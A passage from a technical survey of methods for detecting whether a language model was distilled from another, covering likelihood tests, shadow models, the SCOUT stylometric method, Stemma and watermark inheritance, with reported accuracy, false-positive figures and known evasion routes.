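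When the researchers used only R1's final answers, without its reasoning, the score was right for none of the seven. The final answers are a small part of what R1 writes. On one question set, its responses averaged 5,086 words with the reasoning and 284 without it.

Losing most of the evidence would explain a fall in accuracy to chance, which is 10% with ten candidates, but not a fall to zero. The students had learned to write long reasoning, so training probably raised the likelihood they gave to other candidates' visible reasoning more than the likelihood they gave to R1's short answers. The test would then favor a wrong candidate over the true teacher.

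This is a serious limitation for outsiders, because many providers show customers only the final answer or a summary of the reasoning. It matters less to a provider investigating a theft, which can keep the full reasoning. But a thief who saw only summaries would have trained the student on them, so the provider would need to score the summaries instead. The experiment did not cover this case. The nearest evidence comes from the seven students of Llama 3.3, which writes no separate reasoning. The score ranked Llama first for all seven, but usually by too small a margin to support an accusation.

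### When the true teacher may not be on the list

Choosing the best candidate avoids the need for an absolute threshold, an advantage that *Knowledge Distillation Detection* (2025) points out for a related test on image models. But some candidate always comes first, even if the suspect learned from none of them. Before accusing anyone, Rawat and colleagues therefore look at the margin

δ = s̄₁ − s̄₂

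where s̄₁ and s̄₂ are the two highest average scores. If the true teacher is among the candidates, it should be well ahead of the runner-up. The test reports distillation only if the margin is significantly above a threshold τ with both question sets, and both point to the same teacher. It compares the margin with τ and not with zero because, with about 200 questions, even a trivial lead can be statistically significant.

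τ is hard to choose. The researchers tested each of the 19 students on both question sets, once with the true teacher among the candidates and once without it. A threshold of 0.067 gave the right answer in 65 of these 76 cases, but in only 15 of 28 similar cases with the seven public models, which is barely better than chance.

They then reset the threshold using some of the students and tested it on the others. In one version, the students used to set the threshold included some with the same teacher as the test students, but none with the same starting model. In the other version, none had the same teacher. The table shows the results for the full test. A false detection means that the researchers had removed the true teacher from the candidates and the test identified another candidate as the teacher.

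| True teacher | Students detected | False detections, familiar teacher | False detections, new teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1 of 7 | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |

Students of the two reasoning models had large margins, and students of Llama had small ones. A threshold low enough to catch Llama's students could therefore also flag chance differences among the wrong candidate teachers when the student came from a reasoning model. Rawat and colleagues note that three teachers are too few to be sure of this explanation.

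The right-hand column matters most to an innocent company, which may have trained its model, with permission, on answers from a teacher that the investigator neither listed nor used to set the threshold. In the experiment, the test identified the wrong teacher in 5 of 19 such cases (26%). All 19 students were distilled, so these figures also don't measure how often the test would flag a model that had learned from no teacher.

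When each of the seven public models was tested against a threshold set on the other six, the test detected six of the seven, with no false positives when R1 was removed. All seven had the same teacher, so this doesn't test whether the threshold works for a new teacher.

### The findings on QwQ, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS

Rawat and colleagues then examined three models whose training is disputed or undisclosed. They describe the results as preliminary and insufficient for definite conclusions.

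The clearest result is for QwQ-32B, a reasoning model that Alibaba's Qwen team released in March 2025. The preview version the team published in November 2024 provides a good reference checkpoint. R1, released in January 2025, scored highest by a wide margin with both question sets. The timing is consistent with the Qwen team using R1's outputs after releasing the preview. The team may instead have used another model with a similar style, since the test only compares models on its list.

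For R1, the candidates near the top were OpenAI's o1 and the QwQ preview. The reference checkpoint was DeepSeek-MoE-16B, but Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* gives R1's immediate starting point as DeepSeek-V3-Base, so the score covers the change from one generation of models to another. The same report quotes DeepSeek as acknowledging that some web pages in V3-Base's training data contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025), the company told referees that R1 did not learn by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI. A high score for o1 is compatible with that account, because text collected from the web could also have raised it.

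Rawat and colleagues added a check designed for o1 and its successor o3, which use unusually many characters outside the basic English set, such as bullets and mathematical symbols. They scored o1's text once as written and once with each of these characters replaced by a code, so that "•" became "\u2022". A student of o1 should benefit more from the original characters. The gap was between 0.057 and 0.073 for four students they had trained on o1's summarised reasoning and answers, and at most 0.037 for nine models they did not expect to have learned from o1.

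R1's gap was 0.937, more than twelve times the largest gap among the known students. That is hard to interpret as a measure of how much R1 learned from o1, especially with such a distant reference checkpoint. The choice of checkpoint can change the gap substantially. On the same text, GPT-OSS-120B's gap was 0.83 relative to GPT-2 XL, a much older OpenAI model, and 0.32 relative to the smaller GPT-OSS-20B.

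GPT-OSS is OpenAI's own family of open models, so training it on o1 would not be theft. With GPT-2 XL as the checkpoint, the main test ranked R1 and the QwQ preview highest and o1 low. Rawat and colleagues suggest that o1 may still have been a teacher, because its full reasoning is hidden and R1 and the QwQ preview may have learned from o1. They call this conclusion highly uncertain. If they are right about o1, the test ranked an actual teacher below two models that may have learned from it.

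### Access to probabilities and OpenAI's involvement

The method requires logits, from which the investigator calculates token probabilities, although the paper describes it as needing only black-box access. The test needs the probabilities a model assigns to another model's answer, so an API is not enough if it returns only text or gives probabilities only for tokens the model has just generated. The investigator also needs the same access to the reference checkpoint. This access is easy to get for the public models in the study, which all have downloadable weights, but a competitor with a closed service could block the test by withholding the probabilities.

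One of the six authors, Bob Rotsted, works at OpenAI, and the acknowledgements list gifts from OpenAI, the research institute Ai2 and Apple. OpenAI has an interest in the result for R1 because it has accused DeepSeek of distilling its models. The researchers have published their code, so others can repeat the analysis with different checkpoints and candidates.

### Distillation inference with shadow models

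A provider usually wants to know whether a suspect model was distilled from one particular teacher, its own model, and how often a model that wasn't would produce evidence as strong as the suspect's. *A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference* (Chen and Du, 2026) presents a test that gives this rate as a p-value and doesn't need an earlier checkpoint of the suspect. Instead, the investigator trains shadow models to learn how distilled and independent models behave.

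Chen and Du used Qwen2.5-7B as the teacher and started every other model from Llama 3.2 3B. They trained 50 distilled shadow models on the teacher's step-by-step reasoning and 50 independent ones on the correct answers supplied with the questions. They trained each model on a random half of the same 500 questions. They trained the suspects separately, using the same two procedures.

For each question i, the investigator measures how much probability every model gives to the teacher's reasoning. The 50 distilled models' values are summarised by one bell curve and the independent models' values by another. The evidence from that question is the log of the likelihood ratio:

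λᵢ = log( density of the suspect's value among distilled models / density among independent models )

Suppose the average loss on one question is 0.80 for distilled models and 1.00 for independent ones, with a standard deviation of 0.20 in both groups. A suspect with a loss of 0.85 has a λ of 0.25, so its result is only about 1.3 times as likely for a distilled model as for an independent one. A single question was also weak evidence in the experiment, where it gave an AUC of 0.67.

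The test adds up the values for all 500 questions to get Λ, so if every question gave 0.25, Λ would be 125. The investigator can't convert Λ directly into odds of guilt, because a model that does unusually well on one question may do so on many others for the same reason. Chen and Du therefore rank the suspect's Λ among those of the 50 independent shadow models and compute the p-value from its rank, as the order test does with random orders.

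Every distilled model had a higher total than every independent one, and at a significance level of 0.02 the test flagged all of the distilled models and none of the independent ones.

A suspect can rank no higher than first out of 51, so the lowest p-value the test can give is 1/51, or just under 0.02, however strong the evidence. In the earlier example of 1,000 suspects, 10 of them surrogates, a test that caught all 10 with a false positive rate of 2% would also flag about 20 innocent models. Reaching a p-value of 0.001 would take 999 independent shadow models. Fine-tuning that many small models is feasible, but fine-tuning that many models the size of a leading commercial one would be extremely expensive.

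Chen and Du also tried a version that doesn't need probabilities. At each position in the teacher's reasoning, the investigator gives the suspect model the text so far and checks whether its most likely next token matches the teacher's. This version also separated the groups perfectly. Through an API, it could take one query per token, or 100,000 queries for 500 passages of 200 tokens. The API would also have to let the caller supply the start of the answer.

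### What the provider has to know already

The experiment used questions from the suspects' training data. Chen and Du have in mind a provider that has identified the suspect's account and logged its queries. Such a provider already knows that somebody bought the answers, and the test would add evidence that the suspect model was trained on them. A provider that found a suspicious model on the market, without knowing which accounts its developer had used, would have to guess the questions. Rawat and colleagues' student models were recognisable from questions they had not trained on, but Chen and Du have not shown that their own test works on such questions.

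They also assume that the suspect's developer used the same training procedure as the investigator. In the experiment, the suspects and shadow models had the same starting model, training method and number of passes through the data. A provider would seldom know these details about a competitor. Without them, the suspect's total could be high or low for reasons unrelated to the teacher, and the p-value would no longer be valid. The order test doesn't have this problem because it relies on the owner's random shuffle.

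Training suspects on a paraphrase of the teacher's reasoning, a small change in procedure, lowered their totals into the gap between the two groups. Paraphrasing by a Mistral model lowered them more than paraphrasing by the teacher did. With 20 shadow models of each kind, the test still flagged all of these suspects at the 0.05 level. Training new distilled shadow models on paraphrased text restored the clear separation, but an investigator would first have to suspect that the thief had paraphrased.

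### The missing control for other teachers

One group of shadow models learned from this particular teacher and learned to write out reasoning, while the other learned only reference answers. The poster reports no control model trained on a different teacher's reasoning, so the perfect separation could come partly or mostly from the difference between reasoning and plain answers.

Suppose the average loss on the teacher's reasoning is 0.5 for distilled models and 1.5 for models trained on plain answers, again with a standard deviation of 0.2. A model that learned step-by-step reasoning from a different teacher might have a loss of 0.9. Its λ would be 2.5, which counts as evidence that it was distilled from the first teacher, even though it was never trained on that teacher's outputs.

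The p-value does not prevent this mistake, because it depends only on how many independent shadow models match or exceed the suspect's total. Any suspect above all 50 gets the minimum p-value, even if its total is far below those of the distilled group. The paraphrase experiment shows that the test flags suspects that fall between the independent and distilled groups. A model trained on another teacher's reasoning might fall there too.

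Many innocent suspects would have learned from a different teacher, because developers can legally train on the published reasoning of open models, as the makers of s1.1-32B did with R1's. Rawat and colleagues' experiments covered this case, since each student had learned from one teacher and the test could wrongly identify another as the source. For Chen and Du's test, the investigator could train 50 more shadow models on a different teacher's reasoning about the same questions and rank the suspect against those. A watermark, which *Watermark Basins* (2026) uses to detect distilled models, would be more specific to one provider, but only if the provider had marked its answers before the thief collected them.

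## Identifying a language model's teacher from text alone

An owner who can see only the suspect model's text can't use the likelihood tests and has to look for the teacher's influence in the text itself. Exact wording depends heavily on the prompt's subject, and sentence structure less so.

### Parts of speech as a trace of the teacher

In *Who Taught You That?* (2025), Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues trained small GPT-2 students on answers from five open models, then tried to identify each student's teacher. The tasks were summarising, answering questions and following instructions.

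Two simple approaches failed. Scoring how similar a student's answers were to each candidate teacher's gave an average AUC of about 0.52, barely better than guessing. Picking the candidate that assigned the highest probability to the student's text was also unreliable. Gemma, for example, assigned low probabilities to its own student's summaries of film reviews.

Replacing each word with its part of speech worked better. For example, "Let me check the total" and "Help him carry the box" both become verb, pronoun, verb, article, noun. Wadhwa and colleagues collected the 50 most common sequences of four part-of-speech tags in the teachers' answers, trained a simple classifier to identify each teacher from these sequences, and applied it to the students' text. Accuracy ranged from 51% to 71% across seven datasets, compared with 20% for guessing. A classifier based on sequences of one to four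 words scored between 44% and 68%, and did slightly better than the tags on one dataset.

The true teacher was always among the five candidates, and the classifier had no way to abstain.

### How SCOUT scores a candidate

Jang and colleagues developed this idea into SCOUT, a method published in September 2026 that can also return no teacher. The owner sends the same prompts, 200 in most experiments, to the suspect and to every candidate teacher. The owner then tags the first 2,000 characters of each answer and counts every run of three, four or five tags. Punctuation and formatting marks count too.

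A candidate's profile is the average of these counts over its answers. On mathematical prompts, the most distinctive runs in Llama 3.3's profile come from headings such as "## Step 2". Qwen3-8B's come from phrases containing "let me", and some of GPT-OSS-120B's come from clipped phrases such as "Need third".

Some runs are common in every candidate's writing, so they do little to identify the suspect's teacher. SCOUT divides the standard deviation of each run's frequency across candidates by the run's average frequency, and drops the 15% of runs with the lowest ratios. It then measures the distance from each of the suspect's answers to each profile as 1 minus the cosine similarity of their counts.

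The smallest distance doesn't necessarily identify the teacher, because a candidate with a very ordinary style is close to everyone. SCOUT therefore compares the suspect's distance with those of the other candidates:

Z(S, T) = (average distance from S to T − average distance from the other candidates to T) / σ(T)

Here S is the suspect, T is a candidate, and σ(T) is the standard deviation of the other candidates' distances to T. The method selects the candidate with the lowest Z as the teacher.

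Suppose a suspect's average distance is 0.30 from candidate A and 0.35 from candidate B. The other candidates average 0.32 from A and 0.55 from B, and σ is 0.10 for both. The suspect is slightly closer to A, but the other candidates are also closer to A on average. A's score is therefore −0.2 and B's is −2.0, so SCOUT picks B.

SCOUT abstains if the gap between the two lowest scores, 1.8 in this example, is too small. The owner sets the threshold using students whose teachers are known. In the full test, the gap must be significantly above the threshold on two separate sets of prompts, and both sets must point to the same candidate. An abstention means the text doesn't single out any of the candidates, though one of them may still have been the teacher.

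Jang and colleagues checked whether answer length could explain the results. Matching students to teachers by the number of characters in their answers identified every student of GPT-OSS but none of Qwen's, while SCOUT identified them all. They also retrained 19 students on answers the teachers generated with identical sampling settings, and every student's sentence patterns still moved most towards its own teacher's.

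### Twelve descendants of DeepSeek-R1

A suspect model on the market has often been trained further since it learned from its teacher. Jang and colleagues found public examples among models derived from DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek had trained two Qwen mathematics models on R1's answers, and other groups had developed twelve models from those two. They mostly used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. For ten of the twelve, this later training included no more of R1's text.

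The table shows how many of the twelve each method assigned to R1 from a list of ten candidates. The likelihood test, by Rawat and colleagues, measures how much more probability the suspect assigns to a candidate's answers than an earlier version of the suspect did. The two judges are language models that Jang and colleagues asked to pick the candidate with the most similar style.

| Method | Mathematics (OMI) | Mathematics (s1) | Conversation (OASST1) | Conversation (Dolly) |
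|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCOUT | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Likelihood test, checkpoint from before distillation | 12 | 12 | 0 | 4 |
| Likelihood test, already distilled checkpoint | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Part-of-speech classifier | 9 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Mistral judge | 12 | 11 | 0 | 1 |
| Solar judge | 12 | 12 | 1 | 1 |

On mathematics, SCOUT only matches the likelihood test, but without using token probabilities or an earlier checkpoint. On conversation, every other method mostly fails. Much of SCOUT's advantage there comes from comparing the suspect with the other candidates. When Jang and colleagues used the plain distances instead, R1 ranked first for only two descendants on OASST1 and one on Dolly.

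The conversation results also depend on how many common runs of tags the owner discards. On OASST1, SCOUT identified R1 for all twelve descendants when it dropped 10% or 15% of the runs, but for only five when it dropped 5% and one when it dropped 25%. Jang and colleagues used 15% throughout and describe 10% to 15% as a stable range. Their experiments with students they had trained themselves support the same range, which is somewhat reassuring, but the range is narrow.

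The twelve descendants come from two parent models and share one teacher, so they are much weaker evidence than twelve unrelated students would be. They are so alike that a small change in a setting can reduce the successes from twelve to one. A method that named R1 for every model would also score twelve out of twelve, but SCOUT did not name R1 for the two Qwen models that DeepSeek had started from. However, it had to name a teacher for every model in this experiment, so it matched both to other candidates.

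Jang and colleagues found broader evidence that a teacher's style persists in 13 series of published checkpoints, with five main teachers among them. In all 68 measurements after distillation, the model was closer to its known teacher, relative to the other candidates, than it had been before. This shows that the style survives later training, but not that SCOUT would have named the right teacher each time, because the measurement used the teacher's identity and the earlier checkpoint.

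### Trials with the true teacher removed

Jang and colleagues tested how often SCOUT would identify the wrong model as the teacher. They trained 19 students on mathematical answers, following the design of Rawat and colleagues, and 19 more on conversational answers. They used the same three teachers as that design and the same fourth candidate, which had not taught any of the students. They tested each student once with its teacher among the candidates and once with the teacher removed, in which case SCOUT should abstain.

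The table gives the number of students out of 19. For methods that use a threshold, the false detections come from trials where the researchers set the threshold without any students of the removed teacher.

| Method | Mathematics: detected | Mathematics: false detections | Conversation: detected | Conversation: false detections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCOUT | 18 | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| Likelihood test | 11 | 10 | 13 | 12 |
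| Part-of-speech classifier | 14 | 11 | 11 | 0 |
| Mistral judge | 15 | 6 | 12 | 3 |
| Solar judge | 15 | 4 | 15 | 5 |

SCOUT made no false detections, but with 19 students its true false-detection rate could be as high as about 15% at 95% confidence. The likelihood test did worse here than in the experiments by Rawat and colleagues, so the comparison may be somewhat unfair to it.

SCOUT's detection figures come from thresholds set partly on students of the same teacher, which a provider investigating an unfamiliar teacher would not have. When Jang and colleagues set the thresholds without those students, the number of correct decisions on individual prompt sets fell from 74 to 58 out of 76 for mathematics but hardly changed for conversation.

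The filter also affects false accusations. When SCOUT dropped 25% of the runs, it named a wrong teacher for all 19 mathematics students whose true teacher was missing from both the list and the data used to set the threshold. There were no false detections when it dropped 15% or 50%. An owner should be wary of a result that appears at only one setting.

Like the earlier trials of the likelihood test, these included no models that had learned from no teacher.

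### When the closest candidate isn't the teacher

SCOUT identifies the candidate whose style is unusually close to the suspect's. That candidate may be the teacher, another student of the same teacher, or a model that happens to write in a similar way.

Jang and colleagues tested the second possibility with seven models that had learned from R1. With the usual ten candidates, SCOUT named R1 for all seven. When they added the other six R1 students to each model's list of candidates, SCOUT named R1 for only one of the seven. Plain distances gave the same result, so the comparison with other candidates did not cause the drop. The likelihood test still named R1 for six of the seven when given a checkpoint from before the distillation.

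This makes it easy to accuse the wrong company. Suppose a provider lets a partner train an open model on its answers, and another company trains a model on the open model's text, as the licence allows. If the provider leaves the open model off the list, SCOUT may well identify the provider's model as the teacher. If the provider includes it, SCOUT may identify the open model instead, even when the suspect's developer bought answers from the provider.

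Models from the same family can also be hard to tell apart. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (2026) tested a classifier that combined several kinds of writing features on pairs of models from the same family. The classifier correctly identified which model had produced a text 61% to 83% of the time, depending on the pair, compared with 50% for guessing.

Later training on another model's answers can replace the first teacher's style. Jang and colleagues further trained students of one teacher on 800 answers from a second. SCOUT identified the second teacher in 16 of 36 cases after 40 of these answers, and in all 36 after 200. In a separate experiment, they trained the students on 1,000 answers and then removed the second teacher from the list of candidates. SCOUT identified the first teacher in 6 of 18 cases, the same rate as guessing among the three remaining candidates.

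A thief could therefore hide the source of a model by finishing its training on answers from a second model whose terms permit this. The effect on accuracy depends on which second model the thief uses. In the experiments, switching to a stronger teacher raised median accuracy on two mathematics benchmarks by about 14 percentage points, while switching to a weaker one lowered it by 11 to 14.

No other method of reading the text can entirely avoid this problem. Jang and colleagues proved that for two possible training histories,

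balanced accuracy ≤ (1 + d)/2

where d is the total variation distance between the outputs that the two histories would lead to, meaning the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of outputs. If d is 0.1, even the best possible test is right at most 55% of the time. If a model that learned from a provider and one that didn't would write in exactly the same way, the test can only guess.

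A suspect model can also learn a provider's style from public web pages without querying the provider. In that case, the true source is not among the candidates.

*Who's Behind the Text?* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents ATLAS, a method that adapts an open language model separately to text from GPT, Claude and Gemini, then checks which version best predicts a new text. On six models distilled from known teachers, ATLAS attributed between 63% and 94% of the texts to the right family. It also showed strong resemblances for three models with no reported teacher, attributing 94% of MiniMax-M2.7 Turbo's texts and 85% of Kimi-K2.6's to Claude, and 91% of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's to GPT. Nobody has established where these resemblances came from.

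The figures are consistent with distillation, but ATLAS could only choose one of three families or reject them all. It rejected all three for most texts from two older models, Falcon3 and Granite 3.0, so it doesn't find a strong match for every model. Still, a good match with Claude's style doesn't show whether a developer queried Claude, used another model that had learned from it, or trained on public text. Ko and colleagues describe what they found in these models as resemblance.

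General-purpose models make similar attributions. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked leading models which laboratory had produced a text. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon were right for 98% of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but for at most 35% of those from eight other laboratories. The models usually mistook Kimi K3's writing for Claude's and Qwen3.8's for GPT's. Desai and colleagues suggest distillation as a possible reason, but a model might make the same mistakes without distillation if it knows the style of the three largest laboratories best.

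### Testing for shared weights with Stemma

An owner who suspects that someone copied a model's weights needs a different test. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, July 2026) presents a method for testing whether one language model descends from another through fine-tuning, merging, compression or similar changes. The method needs only text from the suspect model, but choosing the questions requires the source model's logits.

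Stemma uses multiple-choice questions, which turn a language model into something like a classifier. It starts with 3,000 questions from MMLU, a public set of exam questions, and selects those that the source gets wrong in a consistent and unusual way. It asks the source each question with the four options in four different orders. It keeps the question if the source picks the same wrong option in more than half of the orders and is more confident in that option, on average, than in the others. It also discards questions where an unrelated model, Phi-3.5-mini, usually makes the same mistake.

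Stemma selects 40 of the remaining questions, favouring those where the source is most confident and the unrelated model agrees least. The suspect answers each one in all four orders, giving 160 answers, and its score is the share that match the source's wrong option. Like the conferrable fingerprint, Stemma relies on mistakes that independent models seldom share, but the owner doesn't have to train surrogates.

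Zhang and colleagues used 56 public models in seven groups, each descended from one base model. Over 770 pairs of source and suspect, Stemma had an AUC of 0.967 and detected 87.8% of related pairs at a false positive rate of 1%. With 40 random questions, the AUC was 0.751 and the detection rate was 14.3%. Stemma remained accurate when the suspect's instructions and sampling settings changed, with an AUC of 0.995 on a second set of 1,260 pairs.

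Four other tests did much worse on the main benchmark, with AUCs between 0.516 and 0.665, partly because the source and the suspect often received their prompts in different formats. When every model received plain text, the test by Nikolic and colleagues, which compares next tokens, reached an AUC of 0.988, higher than Stemma's 0.965. But Stemma detected more related pairs at the 1% false positive rate, 89.8% compared with 81.6%.

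If 10 of 1,000 suspect models descended from the source, about half of those Stemma flagged would be false positives, so an owner searching the market would still need other evidence. A thief who knows the method could also try to evade it by changing how the stolen model answers MMLU questions. Zhang and colleagues did not test this, but they suggest using private questions as a remedy.

Stemma doesn't identify a distilled model's teacher. Zhang and colleagues group each of the six distilled models in the benchmark with the base model whose weights it started from, so a Mistral model trained on a DeepSeek model's answers counts as a relative of Mistral. For DeepSeek's two distilled Qwen models, Stemma's correct output would be Qwen, while SCOUT's is R1. If a customer trains an open model on a provider's answers, Stemma should therefore find no match with the provider's model, even when the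 training broke the terms of service.

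## Watermarked answers and the models trained on them

A provider can watermark its answers using a secret random key. A model that wasn't trained on those answers has no connection with the key, so the provider can calculate how often such a model would match it by chance. Kuditipudi and colleagues did a similar calculation using the random order of training data. Most fingerprints don't allow this calculation. But a watermark only helps detect extraction if it passes from the answers into the models trained on them.

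### Why planted triggers disappear

In *Intellectual Property Protection of Hyperdimensional Computing Classifiers*, Poursiami, Soleiman and colleagues (2026) tested whether surrogates inherit triggers, the odd inputs with preset labels that some owners use as a watermark. They mainly studied classifiers that store each class as one very long vector, but also tested conventional neural networks.

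The owner made 50 artificial inputs, gave each a random label, and repeated them until they made up about 1% of the training data. With ten classes, an independently trained model has a one in ten chance of matching each random label, even if it predicts some classes more often than others. It should match about 5 of the 50, and has less than a 0.1% chance of matching 14 or more.

To simulate extraction, the researchers sent ordinary inputs to the source model and trained a new model from scratch on the labels it returned. The table shows the average results for conventional neural networks.

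| Task | Surrogate's agreement with source | Triggers matched by source | Triggers matched by surrogate | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 98.5% | 50.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Clothing | 91.6% | 49.7 | 5.3 | 5.0 |
| Spoken letters | 93.5% | 50.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Movement recorded by phones | 90.8% | 50.0 | 7.7 | 8.3 |

No surrogate of any type passed the ownership test, because none of the thief's queries resembled the triggers. When the thief instead stole a neural network's weights and trained them further, the copy still matched almost all 50 triggers.

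Triggers in language models are also easy to defeat. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) attacked ten fingerprinting schemes, most of which use planted fingerprints. Their attacks made at least 94% of the owner's queries fail for nine schemes and 65% for the tenth, while keeping the stolen models useful.

### How a text watermark passes into a student

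A thief can't avoid a watermark that is present in every answer. In one common design, the model combines the secret key with the last few tokens to divide its vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" one, then raises the logits of the green tokens slightly. The lists change at every step, so a reader sees no pattern, but anyone with the key can count the green tokens. Hwang, Nasery and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Fingerprinting Requires Rethinking Watermark Teachers*, give the usual test statistic:

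z = (G − γL) / √(γ(1 − γ)L)

Here L is the number of tokens in the text, G is the number of green ones, and γ is the share of the vocabulary on the green list. If half the vocabulary is green and a 200-token text has 125 green tokens, z is about 3.5. Fewer than one in 3,000 unmarked texts would score that high.

Other watermarks leave the model's probabilities alone and use the key in place of the random number that picks each token.

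A student model trained on watermarked text can learn some of the key's bias toward certain words. If the key favours "so" over "thus" after a particular word, "so" appears there more often in the training text than it otherwise would, and the student may become more likely to produce it too. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) showed that students can learn to produce watermarked text themselves, but lose the ability when trained further on normal text.

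Sander, Fernandez and colleagues used this inheritance to test for distillation in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024). They call text "radioactive" if it leaves a detectable trace in models trained on it. With access to the suspect model's weights, they could detect training on watermarked text with a p-value below 10⁻⁵ even when only 5% of the training text was watermarked. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) also reports this result.

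They also developed a version for suspect models that can be queried only through an API. It checks whether the suspect's text contains more of the tokens that the watermark key favours than would be expected by chance. It counts only tokens whose preceding tokens also occur in a sample of the teacher's watermarked text, because the student is most likely to have learned the preference there.

The test works best when the key uses only one preceding token, because a given token appears in the student's training data much more often than a given run of three tokens. The test also loses power when the thief queries the teacher at a low temperature, because the teacher then picks its most probable token more often and the key can influence fewer choices.

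### Turning text into gradients

*Watermark Basins*, a paper by researchers at Meta, describes a test that doesn't depend on the same short runs of tokens recurring. The idea came from comparing students' weights. The researchers trained one copy of a model on marked answers and another on unmarked answers to the same questions, then subtracted the changes common to both copies. This left a small change specific to the key.

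A provider can't see a suspect's weights, so the test uses another model, called a probe, to estimate this change from text. The probe is a small public model that the provider first trains briefly on unmarked answers from the teacher and then keeps fixed. For a question x and an answer y, the provider computes

g(x, y) = ∇ log p(y | x)

where p is the probability that the probe gives the answer. The gradient g lists how much each of the probe's adjustable weights would have to change, and in which direction, to make the answer more probable. The provider averages the gradients of the suspect's answers. It also averages the gradients of teacher answers marked with the real key, to see whether the two sets of answers would push the probe in the same direction.

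They would do so even without copying, because all mathematical reasoning has a lot in common. The provider therefore computes gradients for text from 43 public models that have never trained on the watermark and finds the 100 directions in which these gradients vary most. It removes those directions from every average gradient d:

d′ = d − UUᵀd

where the columns of U are the 100 directions. The score for a key is the cosine of the angle between what remains of the suspect's gradient and what remains of the gradient for that key. In the experiments with a one-token key, removing these directions raised detection at a 5% false positive rate from 70.2% to 91.7%.

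### Ranking the key among decoys

The score has no fixed scale, so the provider compares it with scores from other keys. It draws M other keys at random, has the teacher generate a set of answers with each, and scores each set in the same way. The p-value comes from the real key's rank among these random keys, just as the order test ranks the real training order among random ones.

With M decoys, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(M + 1), so a provider that wants a false positive rate of 0.1% needs at least 999 decoys. With exactly 999, the real key has to rank above every one of them.

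Unlike Chen and Du's shadow-model test, this requires no extra trained models, only more text from the teacher. In the experiments, each key took about 27 minutes on one graphics processor, or roughly 450 hours for 1,000 keys. The provider does this once for each teacher and subject, and testing each suspect then takes about 1.6 hours.

The ranking controls false positives only on average over all the keys the provider might have drawn, but a provider tests every suspect with the same key. The researchers measured how often each of 1,000 keys would flag unmarked public models at a nominal false-positive rate of 5%. The median key flagged them 4.3% of the time, and the worst flagged them 23% to 26% of the time, depending on how many preceding tokens the watermark used. Chance explains part of this spread, since even if every key had a true rate of 5%, the worst of 1,000 could reach about 13.5%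 in a sample of this size. A provider could check its key on unmarked models before relying on it.

### Results for 1,200 students

The main experiment used a 14-billion-parameter teacher that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. Its watermark came from *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained up to 50 students in each of 24 architectures on the teacher's mathematical reasoning, totaling 1,200 students per watermark setting. The table shows the share they detected with the gradient test and the API version of the 2024 test.

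| Preceding tokens used by the key | Gradient test, 1% false positives | Gradient test, 0.1% | 2024 test, 1% | 2024 test, 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 86% | 79% | 52% | 29% |
| Two | 78% | 66% | 29% | 12% |
| Three | 65% | 45% | 7% | 1.3% |

In the earlier example, 10 of 1,000 suspects are surrogates. If a test detected 45% of the surrogates with a false positive rate of 0.1%, about 82% of the suspects it flagged would be surrogates. If it detected 79% at the same false positive rate, about 89% would be.

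The results only partly support the argument in *Watermark Basins* that the test mostly misses students that failed to learn the task, and that a thief could therefore escape detection only by giving up the ability worth stealing. The smallest students solved about 1% of school mathematics problems and were rarely detected. But students built on Qwen3-8B-Base solved 87%, and with a three-token key the test caught only 24% of them at the 0.1% level. It caught 92% of students built on the instruction-tuned version of the same model, although those students were only slightly more accurate.

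Detection also depended on the teacher. With a three-token key and the same starting model for the students, the test detected 30% of GPT-OSS-120B's students and all of Llama 3.1 8B's at the 0.1% level. Lowering the temperature of the stolen answers to 0.5 reduced the detection rate at the 1% level from 99% to 51%, while the 2024 test's rate fell to 2%.

The provider must also test a suspected copy on the subject the thief asked about. When the researchers tested student models trained on mathematics answers with new problems from the same collection, they detected 83% at the 1% level with a three-token key. They detected 10% with easier school problems, 4% with programming questions and 1% with general conversation, which is no better than chance. A provider that doesn't know the subject could test several, but each extra test raises the chance of a false accusation. Five tests at the 0.1%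 level could together flag up to 0.5% of innocent models.

### Training on unmarked text afterwards

A thief can hide the watermark by training the student further. When the researchers fine-tuned students on 1,900 unmarked answers about programming and science, detection at the 5% level fell to between 3% and 6%, about the rate expected by chance. The students' average accuracy on school mathematics rose by one to five percentage points. Training on 1,206 unmarked mathematics answers in eight languages weakened the signal less, leaving detection between 21% and 33%.

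Reinforcement learning had little effect on the signal, and the test still detected every student at the 5% level. But these training runs changed the students' weights far less than fine-tuning did, so a longer run might weaken the signal more. Storing the weights at 8-bit precision or pruning 10% of them also left the signal almost intact.

The researchers could still detect most of the fine-tuned students with access to the weights and the exact answers used in the original distillation. A provider would have those answers only if it had identified the thief's account and kept its records. On other questions, the detection rate fell by 41 to 87 percentage points. The students had evidently memorized their training examples, but that doesn't show that the watermark had survived.

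The thief can also rewrite the answers before training on them. Moderate rewriting by another language model reduced detection at the 5% level to 33% with a one-token key and 5% with a three-token key. Students trained on the rewritten answers solved over 77% of school problems, compared with 68% to 69% for those trained on the originals.

### Stronger marks and worse answers

A provider can make a green-list watermark easier to inherit by favouring green tokens more strongly, but the model then sometimes picks a poor word because it is green. Despite its name, the method in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (Xu, Robey and colleagues, 2026) is a watermark, designed to be easier to detect for the same loss of quality.

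It uses a small proxy model to stand in for the unknown student. At each step, the provider looks up the probability q(t) that the proxy gives each token t, and calculates

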